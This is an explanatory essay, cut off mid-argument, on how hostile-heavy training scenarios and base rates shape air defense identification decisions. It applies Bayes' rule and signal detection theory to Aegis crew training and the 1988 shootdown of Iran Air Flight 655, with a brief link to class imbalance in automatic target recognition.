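# Hostile-heavy training and test scenarios in air defense, and class imbalance in AI target recognition

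## How the share of hostile aircraft changes an identification decision

Air defense means finding aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship, a force or a territory, and shooting down those that attack. Crews work mostly from a screen, on which a radar system displays each object it detects and follows as a track. They must judge whether a track is hostile from its behavior, its radio replies and whatever else they know. An error is called a miss if the crew judges a hostile track not hostile, and a false alarm if they judge a friendly, civil or nonexistent target hostile. If they fire after a false alarm, they may kill civilians or commit fratricide, which means hitting their own or an allied force.

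How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of all tracks in a setting that are hostile. Crews have often practiced on scenarios in which most aircraft attack, then served where almost every aircraft was friendly or civilian. In the best-known cases, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, and US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. How much hostile-heavy practice contributed to either case is debatable. A similar question arises for automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military targets in radar, infrared or optical data, because its developers also choose the mix of examples on which they train and test it. The same probability theory applies to crews and software.

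### From detection to engagement

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a former research agency of the US Congress, divided an attack into steps in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993). Someone detects an object, classifies it through a series of narrowing questions, decides whether to attack, and then attacks. Classifying an aircraft as hostile does not automatically lead to a decision to attack, since a missile unit may have no missile that can reach it. OTA found that mechanical malfunction alone causes very few cases of fratricide. In almost all cases, people deliberately fire at a target they have mistaken for an enemy, so correct information at any step could have prevented the attack.

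US doctrine requires a separate permission for each of the later steps. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), identification authority is the right to label a track. Commit authority is the right to prepare against it, for instance by sending a fighter toward it. Engagement authority is the right to order a weapon fired at it. The 2007 edition adds that a "hostile" symbol on the shared data link normally does not by itself authorize anyone to fire.

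Identification can be positive, based on a sighting or electronic means, or procedural, based on whether the aircraft keeps to the routes, altitudes, headings and times set for friendly and civil traffic. The 2007 edition includes a sample decision chart that combines the two. The operator looks first for an encrypted military reply or a position report over a data link, then for other military codes, then for a civil air route together with civil codes, and then at flight profile and safe corridors, before labeling the track friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, and Patriot can both run such rules automatically, which saves time when the sky is crowded. The Joint Chiefs warn that this automation can also lead to mistaken identification and fratricide.

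### What IFF can show

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a companion chapter by OTA, describes the American system, the Mark XII. The interrogator sends two pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between them determines the kind of reply: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2, and 8 for Mode 3. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with up to twelve pulses in fixed time slots, which allows 4,096 different codes. Because the interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar, the operator can match a reply to a track by its direction.

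Modes 1 and 2 are military. Military and civil aircraft both use Mode 3, known in civil use as Mode A, which air traffic controllers use to tell flights apart. A Mode 3 reply therefore does little to identify an aircraft as military or civil unless it can be compared with a flight plan or an air route. Mode C, another civil mode, reports altitude. Mode 4 is the encrypted military mode. Its query contains up to 32 pulses of enciphered data, and a transponder does not reply to a query it cannot validate.

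A valid Mode 4 reply strongly supports "friend". Three months before the invasion of Iraq, the Air, Land, Sea Application Center's four-service manual *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) still treated Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friendly platforms. It also told commanders to prepare for times when Mode 4 did not work normally. The National Security Agency withdrew its certification of Mode 4 in October 2003. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, corrects known shortcomings of the older mode, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a paper from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

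Silence is much weaker evidence, because neutral aircraft without military equipment and friends with failed transponders do not answer either. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, noted that a question-and-answer system identifies only friends with compatible, working equipment. Pilots also switch their transponders off. Several told OTA that they had done so on entering enemy airspace over Vietnam, for fear that replying to a query would give away their position. How far silence should move a crew toward "hostile" depends on how many friends are also silent and how many hostile aircraft there were to begin with.

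### Bayes' rule and a worked case

Bayes' rule handles both quantities. In its odds form it reads:

odds of "hostile" after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of "hostile" before it

If p is the base rate, the odds that a track is hostile, before considering the evidence, are p/(1−p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the track is hostile, divided by its probability if the track is not.

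Suppose a crew or program calls 95% of hostile tracks hostile (its hit rate) and also calls 5% of other tracks hostile (its false-alarm rate). A "hostile" call then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, so it multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 19. If 80% of tracks are hostile, the odds rise from 4:1 to 76:1, and the call is right 98.7% of the time. If 0.1% are hostile, the odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999, and the call is right only 1.9% of the time. In that case, 10,000 tracks would include 10 hostile ones, and the crew would flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 of the 9,990 harmless tracks.

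The crew distinguishes hostile from harmless aircraft equally well in both settings, but its precision, the share of "hostile" calls that are correct, is far lower where hostile aircraft are rare. With these error rates, precision falls below one half when fewer than 5% of aircraft are hostile. An examiner who scored this crew by precision in a hostile-heavy exercise would see near-perfect results but learn almost nothing about how the crew would do over a busy air route. The examiner would need the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and enough harmless tracks in the exercise to measure the false-alarm rate.

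The same problem arises in other fields where targets are rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats it as a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, the inference from a large likelihood ratio to a high probability of guilt. When the base rate is far below the false-alarm rate, most of the people a surveillance system flags are innocent, even if the false-alarm rate is itself low. In a well-known example from computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting network intruders needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate must be. In the air defense example, with a base rate of 0.1% and a 95% hit rate, the false-alarm rate must fall to about one in a thousand before a "hostile" call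 is as likely to be right as wrong.

### Where to set the criterion

So far the two error rates have been fixed. In practice a crew can trade one against the other by demanding more or less evidence, as signal detection theory describes. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) sets out the basic version, in which the evidence on each occasion is a single quantity. This quantity tends to be higher when a target is present, but random variation makes its distributions with and without a target overlap. The observer picks a decision criterion and calls a track hostile whenever the evidence exceeds it. A low ("liberal") criterion gives few misses and many false alarms, and a high ("conservative") criterion does the reverse.

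The criterion is separate from sensitivity, which is how far apart the two distributions lie. If both are normal curves of equal variance, the standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. An observer with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29, which is very high.

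A confusing display or a failed transponder lowers sensitivity, while an expectation of attack lowers the criterion. Either change produces false alarms, so a single mistaken shootdown isn't enough to tell which one was responsible.

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on what the errors cost. Calling a track hostile risks the cost of a false alarm, weighted by the chance that the track is harmless. Letting it pass risks the cost of a miss, weighted by the chance that it is hostile. The crew keeps its expected cost lowest by calling "hostile" whenever the second product is larger than the first. With Bayes' rule, that comes to requiring a likelihood ratio of at least

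(1−p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This ratio applies to the exact evidence observed. The figure of 19 above was an average over all cases the crew would call hostile, from marginal to obvious.

Suppose first that the two errors are equally serious. At a base rate of 80%, the required ratio is 0.25, so the crew should call a track hostile even when the evidence alone leans somewhat toward friend. With this criterion, they catch 98% of attackers and raise false alarms on about 11% of harmless tracks, which does little damage when few tracks are harmless. If they use the same criterion where only 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, they raise about 1,100 false alarms.

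At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is 999. A crew that applies it raises about one false alarm in the 10,000 tracks but catches only a third of the attackers. The false-alarm figure is illustrative, because it comes from the far tail of a normal curve and real evidence may well have fatter tails. Few commanders would accept this result, which follows from assuming that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. The table shows how the best criterion performs as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm, with d′ still at 3.29 and 10 attackers among 10,000 tracks.

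| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | False alarms | Attackers caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 95 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9.5 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 9.8 |

The last row reproduces the criterion that was best at 80% hostile when a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. A crew that keeps using it in peaceful traffic acts as if one missed attacker were as bad as 4,000 false alarms. Someone counting only lives might defend that ratio for an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard and a track that can only be a single-seat jet, but it is very hard to defend if the track may be an airliner. A liberal criterion is therefore not in itself an error. Nor do many false alarms show that a crew misjudged the base rate, because the crew may have judged it correctly and feared a miss.

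Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to fire, reflect such costs. OTA explained that during hostilities the Navy assumed an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it was shown to be friendly or at least nonthreatening. Fighter crews defending a wide area assumed the opposite, because an attacker who got past them would meet further layers of defense. The Joint Chiefs allow a commander under mass attack to accept weaker identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to keep attackers from getting through to their targets. For theater ballistic missiles (range under 5,500 kilometers), the 2007 edition recommends rules that permit immediate engagement, because their flight profile is distinctive and there is very little time to intercept them.

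In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders went to the opposite extreme and kept Patriot on permanent hold against aircraft, in effect an infinitely high criterion. Friendly aircraft repeatedly violated the Army's air defense areas, but according to OTA no ground unit shot one down. Patriot also contributed essentially nothing to defense against aircraft.

Personal danger also affects the criterion. OTA reported that in air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A gun crew that cannot fire until a jet is almost overhead has little time, and a miss may get them killed.

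### Three base rates

The p in these formulas can refer to three different quantities, and arguments about the shootdowns easily slide between them.

The training base rate is the share of hostile tracks in a crew's practice or test scenarios. Scenario writers choose this rate, and they have good reason to set it high, because a crew needs to practice against many attacks to learn how to handle one. The traffic base rate is the share of hostile tracks in the area where the crew serves. The decision-point base rate is the share of hostile tracks among the tracks there that are still unresolved when somebody must decide whether to fire.

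The share of hostile aircraft among tracks that need a decision can be far higher than their share of all traffic. Suppose that IFF replies and known air routes clear 99% of the harmless tracks in the example and none of the attackers. About 100 harmless tracks remain beside the 10 hostile ones, which raises the base rate from 0.1% to 9%. The liberal criterion, which gave 1,100 false alarms across all the tracks, gives about 11 among these 110. Anyone who compares a crew's error with the total number of flights overhead, rather than with the number that needed a decision, will exaggerate how improbable a hostile track was at the moment of decision.

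But even at 9%, about ten in eleven of the unresolved tracks are harmless, although all of them have failed the usual checks. OTA anticipated this situation in 1993, writing that where the United States had overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random would probably be friendly, and failure to answer an IFF query would probably not justify firing.

Filtering can also lead a crew to count the same evidence twice. In the example, the failed checks have a likelihood ratio of 100 and have already raised the rate to 9%. A crew that starts from 9% and counts the missing IFF reply against the aircraft again will put the odds at about ten to one that it is hostile, when the true odds are ten to one that it is not. The friendly aircraft that remain after filtering are also unusual. A damaged aircraft returning with a dead transponder may also be off its route and out of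 radio contact, so several signs that look like independent evidence of hostility may share one innocent cause.

Bayes' rule does not use the training base rate once a crew knows the share of hostile aircraft around it. The training rate can then affect a decision only through people's habits and expectations, or through what a program has learned from its data. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (2024) is part of a literature on how people learn a criterion from the rewards that follow their answers. This literature makes it at least plausible that practice sets the criterion. Expectations also have other sources. A crew that has just been warned of an attack should expect hostile tracks, however common they were in its exercises.

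OTA reported that analysis of air defense training exercises showed that when "hostile" aircraft had just attacked a unit, its gunners were much more likely to judge the next airplane hostile than if the previous one had been friendly. The gunners had not been taught to do this, and OTA gave no figure for the size of the effect. Because the effect was from one aircraft to the next within an exercise, it is weaker evidence about habits that a crew might carry from months of practice into a deployment with quite different traffic.

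## What Aegis crews trained and were tested on before July 1988

To judge whether the crew of the Vincennes arrived in the Persian Gulf already in the habit of expecting attackers, we first need to know what they had practiced, which depended a good deal on the ship's equipment. The US Navy began planning Aegis in the mid-1960s to protect its fleets against massed attack, in which many aircraft and missiles arrive almost together. The system combines a radar that tracks many targets with computers that can guide several missiles at once. The first ship to carry it was the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, and the Vincennes was of the same class.

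In the open ocean, long radar range gives a crew time to work out what is approaching. An aircraft flying six nautical miles a minute takes 30 minutes to arrive if the radar detects it 180 miles away, but only eight if it takes off from an airfield 48 miles away. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft primarily for the open ocean, and that naval weapons often reacted faster than sensors could evaluate a target. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Crews still had to judge that themselves, with much less time when they were close to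 an airfield.

One of the automatic identification rules aboard the Vincennes labeled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. A supersonic attacker could meet these criteria but a subsonic airliner could not, so the rule left the harder cases to the crew.

### The sea trials of 1983 and 1984

The Navy tested Aegis aboard the Ticonderoga in September 1983 and in April and September 1984, firing live missiles at drones. In the April trials the ship reportedly destroyed 10 of 11 drones. In one raid, four drones came in together, two aimed at the Ticonderoga and one each at an imaginary battleship and an imaginary oiler that the cruiser had to protect.

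Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because members feared the services were not testing weapons thoroughly or realistically. In 1986 the office assured Congressman Denny Smith that the cruiser tests had been as realistic as safety and equipment allowed. Smith and three other members then asked for an outside review, and GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) disputed the office's assurance.

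GAO found that the crew knew a great deal about each attack in advance. Safety rules and the shape of the test range limited the drones to one predictable sector, and Navy testers told GAO that it took no "mental magician" to know where they would come from. In April 1984 the Ticonderoga's commander also learned the threat sector just beforehand. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and listed the aircraft that would launch the drones, so the crew could work out what kind of drone to expect. Before each test with jamming, aircraft dropped chaff (metal strips that clutter a radar screen) and then left the area, which gave the crew further warning.

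The testers argued that such warning did not matter because Aegis can operate automatically. This is a reasonable defense of a test of reaction speed, but not of a test of identification, because even in automatic operation someone has decided beforehand which tracks the system should treat as hostile.

GAO also objected that the Navy had run too few trials of any one scenario to support statistical conclusions. Even if all 11 drones in April 1984 count as equivalent trials, a score of 10 out of 11 is consistent with a true success rate from about 59% to almost 100%. The score covers the whole sequence from detection to interception, so it does not measure identification separately.

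The evidence on false alarms is even thinner, because no count of neutral or civil tracks in these trials is public. The trials may have included some, since GAO deleted classified passages on the targets and on how severely the tests stressed the equipment. If they included none, the base rate of hostile tracks was 100% and the trials could not measure false alarms. Adding a few harmless aircraft would not have helped much. A crew that correctly left all 11 of 11 harmless aircraft alone could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, the Navy would have needed about 3,000 harmless tracks with no false alarms.

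Critics mostly wanted tests to simulate the enemy more convincingly. In a report on test resources, GAO (1983) wrote that realistic testing requires simulators and aerial targets that duplicate the enemy's weapons as closely as possible. In testimony that same month, GAO warned that no existing target could reasonably imitate a supersonic cruise missile skimming the sea, so the Ticonderoga would deploy without having shown that it could stop one. GAO also urged the Pentagon to closely monitor a Navy proposal to modify a target so that it could "fully test Aegis". The checklist behind the 1988 review covered weather, clutter, IFF and the fidelity of the threat, but it had no item on neutral or civil aircraft. GAO's staff had finished their fieldwork in March 1988, before the shootdown, so the checklist is decent evidence of what informed critics then meant by a realistic test.

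A different crew took part in these trials, so they cannot have formed habits aboard the Vincennes. They are relevant to what the Navy knew when it sent Aegis to the Gulf. The Navy had some evidence of how well a forewarned crew could stop attackers but, as far as the public record shows, no evidence of how often a crew would mistake a harmless aircraft for an attacker.

### The Vincennes prepares for the Gulf

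On 20 April 1988 the Navy ordered the Vincennes to leave a fleet exercise, and it sailed from San Diego only five days later. Its main task was to counter the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could fire from the shore. The table draws on Fogarty's findings and on the training summary that Dotterway compiled from them in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). In a war-at-sea strike exercise, friendly aircraft play an enemy force attacking ships.

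| Dates | Exercise | Attacks practiced | Harmless aircraft in the published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 February 1988 | Simulated Gulf escort, part of a fleet exercise | Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, small boats, swimmers | None |
| 8–19 April | Second fleet exercise, left early | Repeated war-at-sea strikes, Silkworm missiles, fast patrol boats | None |
| 9–12 May | Training off Subic Bay, Philippines | One war-at-sea strike, Silkworm profiles, fast patrol boats | Military and normal air traffic |
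| 6–20 May | Three rules-of-engagement exercises | No details | No details |
| 21–24 May | Training with a carrier group, Gulf of Oman | War-at-sea strike, Silkworm profiles | None |

"None" in the last column means only that the findings do not mention any harmless aircraft. Airliners may well have passed over an exercise off southern California, and a summary of a week's training would probably leave them out. But the omission reflects the priorities of the officers who recorded the training. They listed the attacks it contained but, except for the exercise near Subic Bay, did not record whether the crew had any harmless aircraft to identify.

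The February exercise came closest to the ship's actual assignment, because it simulated escorting tankers through the Gulf. The findings do not describe its "terrorist aircraft". The standing orders for the American force in the Gulf warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment, and listed nonmilitary aircraft among the examples. If the exercise followed that warning, the one civil-looking aircraft the crew practiced against was an attacker. Such a drill prepares a crew for a real danger, but it also teaches them to give less weight to ordinary behavior as a sign of innocence. They would need to practice with many ordinary aircraft that were harmless to learn how much weight to give it.

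Because the ship left early, it missed two further Middle East Force exercises, at Point Mugu in California and Barking Sands in Hawaii. These probably would not have given the crew practice at recognizing an airliner. Both sites are missile ranges, where controllers normally keep civil aircraft away for safety, and the findings list only attacks for the February exercise, which belonged to the same series.

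### Sorting aircraft near Clark Air Base

The best evidence that the crew did not train only on attackers is a mock strike on the ship by 17 aircraft on 9 May. The Air Force provided four Wild Weasels, which hunt air defense radars, and six jets with Pave Tack targeting pods. The Marines provided four A-6 bombers and three F/A-18 fighters. The next day, participants reconstructed the exercise from the ship's display data and found that the crew had needed to pick out the attackers from numerous other aircraft, including Air Force jets in separate air-to-air missile practice and normal traffic around Clark Air Base.

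The findings don't include a count of the "numerous" other aircraft. With 17 attackers, the hostile share would have been 50% if there were 17 other aircraft, 9% if there were 170, and 1% if there were almost 1,700. So the share on 9 May was lower than in a drill with only attackers, but probably still far higher than on a quiet patrol.

Dotterway wrote that the reconstruction showed the ship had "effectively discriminated" between the attackers and the rest, but Fogarty found only that the ship had to discriminate between them. Fogarty added that the crew's primary source for telling friendly from belligerent aircraft was Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF. A more heavily censored copy of the Department of Defense report omits both the sentence about Mode 4 and the number of attackers, so anyone who relied on that copy could easily take the exercise for better practice than it was.

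Mode 4 can't distinguish an attacker from an airliner, because neither sends a valid reply. Suppose that 95% of friendly military aircraft answer a Mode 4 query correctly and that attackers never do. If the only alternative to an attacker is a friendly military aircraft, the lack of a valid reply has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, in favor of "hostile". The ratio falls to 1 if the only alternative is an airliner, so the lack of a valid reply is then no evidence either way.

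The exercise attackers were also American aircraft, so they presumably flew with Mode 4 switched off or had some other arrangement that the findings do not explain. If the crew sorted most aircraft by Mode 4, then most of the harmless ones were probably military. There may have been few civil flights near Clark, or they may have been too far from the ship for anyone to have to decide about them. A crew could therefore do very well on 9 May without having to recognize an airliner.

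To do that, they would have needed to combine weaker signs: a Mode 3 code matched against a flight plan, a published air route, a steady climb, a timetable, a conversation with air traffic control. Fogarty considered Mode 3 the least reliable IFF mode for deciding whether to fire, and judged altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. Each of these signs has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than a valid Mode 4 reply. People have to learn how far to trust each sign and how to combine them quickly, and they don't practice either skill when they sort friends by an encrypted reply.

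### "What if?" drills and the verdict on training

The crew also drilled informally on the month-long voyage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach*, published four weeks after the shootdown, they played a traditional Navy game called "What If?", in which they acted out responses to scenarios and quizzed each other on tactics and the rules of engagement. The scenarios included an Iranian patrol boat training its guns on the ship, a missile battery on shore locking on with its radar, and the ship sailing into a minefield while escorting a tanker. The newspaper reported that the crew paid little attention to the possibility of an unidentified aircraft flying inside a commercial air lane but away from its center.

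That last description matches the Iranian airliner so closely that it deserves some suspicion, because after any accident one can find that nobody rehearsed that exact case. The account of where the scenarios came from is more informative. Ships based most of them on reports that earlier crews filed after deployments. Because no ship had encountered mines in the Gulf, crews heading there in 1987 gave them little attention until the tanker Bridgeton struck one on the first escort mission. The Vincennes's crew then trained extensively on mines and also studied the frigate USS Stark, which failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet in May 1987 and lost 37 men.

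Choosing scenarios this way overrepresents attackers, even if nobody intends it, because a missile hit on a ship leads to a long report and an airliner's uneventful flight across the Gulf usually leads to none. The attack on the Stark was a miss in the sense used here, and the natural lesson from a miss is to fire sooner. Before July 1988 the Navy had no comparable false alarm in the Gulf from which to learn the opposite lesson.

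The three rules-of-engagement exercises may have partly corrected this. Fogarty found that they tested whether the crew interpreted the Gulf rules properly and responded correctly, and rules of engagement cover when to hold fire as well as when to shoot. Of all the recorded training, these exercises are the most likely to have included aircraft that the crew was supposed to leave alone. Without the exercise scripts, it is impossible to tell how many they included or whether any was an airliner.

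Overall, Fogarty judged the ship "adequately trained to perform her missions". It held the Navy's highest readiness ratings when it received its orders and again when it joined the Gulf force, although Dotterway describes these ratings as self-assessments. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, and two of his senior officers testified that they had been well prepared. Fogarty praised the air defense team, except for the officer serving as anti-air warfare coordinator on 3 July, who had not completed his qualification for the post. That officer's inexperience could have caused errors regardless of the mix of aircraft in the drills.

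The verdict on training is easy to accept by the standards of the Navy's own program. The crew had fired two practice missiles successfully in May and rehearsed nearly every kind of attack the Gulf force feared. But Fogarty seems to have had doubts about whether the program suited the Gulf, since he recommended that crews who must operate among commercial aircraft should train among them.

The crew learned about civil traffic in the introductory briefing for ships joining the Gulf force, which described the commercial air picture as "very complex but ordered" and instructed them to be concerned about aircraft that departed from the normal pattern. The briefing did not cover particular routes or schedules, so the crew had to learn the normal pattern mostly by watching it.

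## Iran Air Flight 655: the aircraft in the Gulf and the aircraft the crew expected

The crew had plenty of civil traffic to watch. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. The Department of Defense investigation under Rear Admiral Fogarty reported that at least 1,775 commercial flights, about 250 a day, passed through the area of Oman's air traffic control center in the week ending 13 July 1988. This count is only a rough guide to what appeared on the Vincennes's screens in June, because it comes from the week after the shootdown and covers more airspace than any single ship could see. Fogarty's more cautious figure for the Gulf itself was over 1,000 commercial flights a week.

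### Which aircraft the ships challenged

When a crew could not identify an aircraft or was concerned about its course, they challenged it by radio, asking the pilot to state his intentions or turn away. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges between 2 June and 2 July. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Fogarty did not say who received the other 23.

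If June traffic matched the July count, about 7,900 commercial flights passed in those 31 days, and the ships challenged roughly one in 4,000. Fogarty gave no total for Iranian military flights. If there were 250, they made up 3% of the flights in the two groups combined but received 98% of the challenges.

This can happen without any bias on the crew's part. A crew clears most airliners at a glance from their height, route and Mode 3 code, and spends its time on the remaining tracks. Challenging every aircraft would have been dangerous. On 8 June USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight almost continuously as it was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another civil aircraft, and the American embassy had to apologize. But selective challenging shapes what a crew remembers. A sailor who thought back over a month of doubtful tracks would recall Iranian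 military aircraft almost every time, although most aircraft in the area were civil.

However, a military aircraft was not necessarily hostile. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping was on 2 February, when two F-4 fighters fired missiles at a tanker, so apparently none of the 125 challenges went to an aircraft that attacked. If the 125 cases were independent, the true attack rate could still have been as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence, but it was clearly low.

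The crews had reason to think that a doubtful track was a military aircraft that would leave when warned. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides, wrote in a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article that Iranian military aircraft went home once a ship pointed its missile radar at them. An aircraft that kept coming did not fit this pattern, and might be the first real attacker or an airliner whose pilots did not know that anyone was calling them.

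The crew had also formed an idea of how airliners behave. Captain Rogers told the investigators that airliners flew exactly along the centerline of their airway, and higher than the reported altitude of the aircraft he shot down. This describes airliners in cruise fairly well, but not one that has just taken off nearby. Fogarty considered cruising airliners relatively easy to identify if they did not approach Iran. The crew had seen many of these but very few like Flight 655, which flew from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, on Sundays and Tuesdays. If it kept to that schedule in June, it flew on only four earlier days when the Vincennes was patrolling just west of the Strait of Hormuz.

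### The "unknown assumed enemy" rule

American crews in the Gulf had a standing rule to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator on the Vincennes gave Flight 655 this label as it crossed the coast, before anyone had noticed anything suspicious about it. Minutes later he gave the same label to an Iranian C-130 transport.

The label did not authorize anyone to fire. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The label indicated only where an aircraft had taken off. An airliner and a fighter from the same runway both received it, so it did not help distinguish them (its likelihood ratio between the two was 1).

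Admiral Crowe, in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings, argued that the crew's later mistake in calling the aircraft an F-14 was not critical. Without it, he wrote, the track would have remained an assumed enemy, and the captain would have had to treat it just as he would an F-14. Crowe also counted takeoff from a military airfield among the captain's reasons for suspicion. The "assumed enemy" label and this reason both rest on where the aircraft took off, so treating them as separate evidence counts much the same fact twice.

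Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement that he would have the guidance on tracks from Iran corrected. He also ordered a change to the criteria for labeling an aircraft commercial, though censors removed the details. The guidance on tracks from Iran put an expectation of hostility into the crew's written orders, so they would have started by assuming such a track was hostile even if every training exercise had included many airliners.

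### Seven minutes

The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery began firing at Iranian small boats at 06:43 UTC on 3 July. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles from the cruiser. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield.

The petty officer who supervised identification checked the list of commercial flights and found no match. In *The Fog of War*, a short account by the director of the Navy's history office, Cox (2018) attributes this to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's departure after its scheduled time of 06:20.

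The petty officer also queried the aircraft by IFF. His panel accepted replies only from a set distance, and this setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and the panel showed a Mode 2 reply, code 1100, which probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. At about 06:50 he announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the large display. Flight 655 sent only a Mode 3 code, 6760, throughout its flight, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2.

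Within a minute, the officer advising Rogers on air defense told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The findings do not mention anyone following up on the remark.

When the aircraft passed 20 miles, Rogers held his fire. The range and altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track air traffic, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's system showed it climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and 38 seconds later the first missile hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died.

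### What scenario fulfillment meant

Fogarty called the reports of descent "scenario fulfillment." He wrote that after the Mode 2 reply, the tactical information coordinator appeared to have unconsciously distorted the flow of data to make the evidence fit a preconceived scenario. He drew heavily on the opinion of Navy medical experts.

Fogarty's claim is narrower than his term suggests, because it concerns only one man and the last part of the flight. The "scenario" was that an F-14 was attacking the ship, and Fogarty traced the man's conviction to the Mode 2 report a few minutes earlier. He did not say that anyone had learned the scenario in an exercise. If hostile-heavy training contributed, it made the crew quicker to believe the aircraft was an F-14 or slower to give up that belief, but Fogarty's term is not evidence of either.

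The diagnosis is also uncertain. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School study, quotes a draft by the medical team that Rogers had published in his memoir. The team considered it "highly implausible" that five or more operators at separate displays had all made the same perceptual error. Roberts also observes that psychologists who had read only Fogarty's report later told Congress that stress had contributed, which turned Fogarty's speculation into an accepted finding.

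The five operators may not have been independent, though. They could hear the coordinator on a shared voice circuit, and toward the end he was reportedly yelling. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of firing. Flight 655 had climbed past that height more than 25 miles from the ship and descended through it again only after the missiles hit, so some of what the operators remembered as an attacker approaching was probably the wrecked airliner falling.

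Dotterway proposed a different explanation in her 1992 thesis, that the crew had looked at another aircraft's data. The Vincennes first numbered Flight 655 as track 4474. The Sides had numbered it 4131, and the cruiser's computer adopted that number. A British ship then transmitted 4474 over the data link as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who still asked for 4474 would get the wrong aircraft's data. Cox presents this mix-up as fact and says that Rogers asked for track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots.

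Two of the Vincennes crew later remembered their target flying at 445 or 450 knots, a speed that Flight 655 never approached. Those figures are close to the 448 knots the system showed when an operator on the ship briefly selected track 4474 at 06:52. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion caused by the reuse of 4474. He also allowed that the coordinator might have read out the falling range and that others took it for altitude.

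A mix-up of track numbers would explain why the crew reported a descent, even if their expectations had distorted nothing, but it cannot explain why they first thought the aircraft was an F-14. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the second track 4474 appeared on his screen.

### How likely was an attacker from Bandar Abbas?

Hundreds of airliners flew each day and hardly any fighters, but few of those airliners took off from Bandar Abbas and headed out over the Gulf. The crew knew that this aircraft had done both, so the overall traffic figures make their belief that it was a fighter look less reasonable than it was.

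The civil schedule for Bandar Abbas on 3 July had ten entries but only six flight numbers. Several entries shared a flight number and a departure time, presumably because one aircraft made several stops. Five of the six flights served cities inside Iran, and Flight 655 was the only one due to cross the Gulf.

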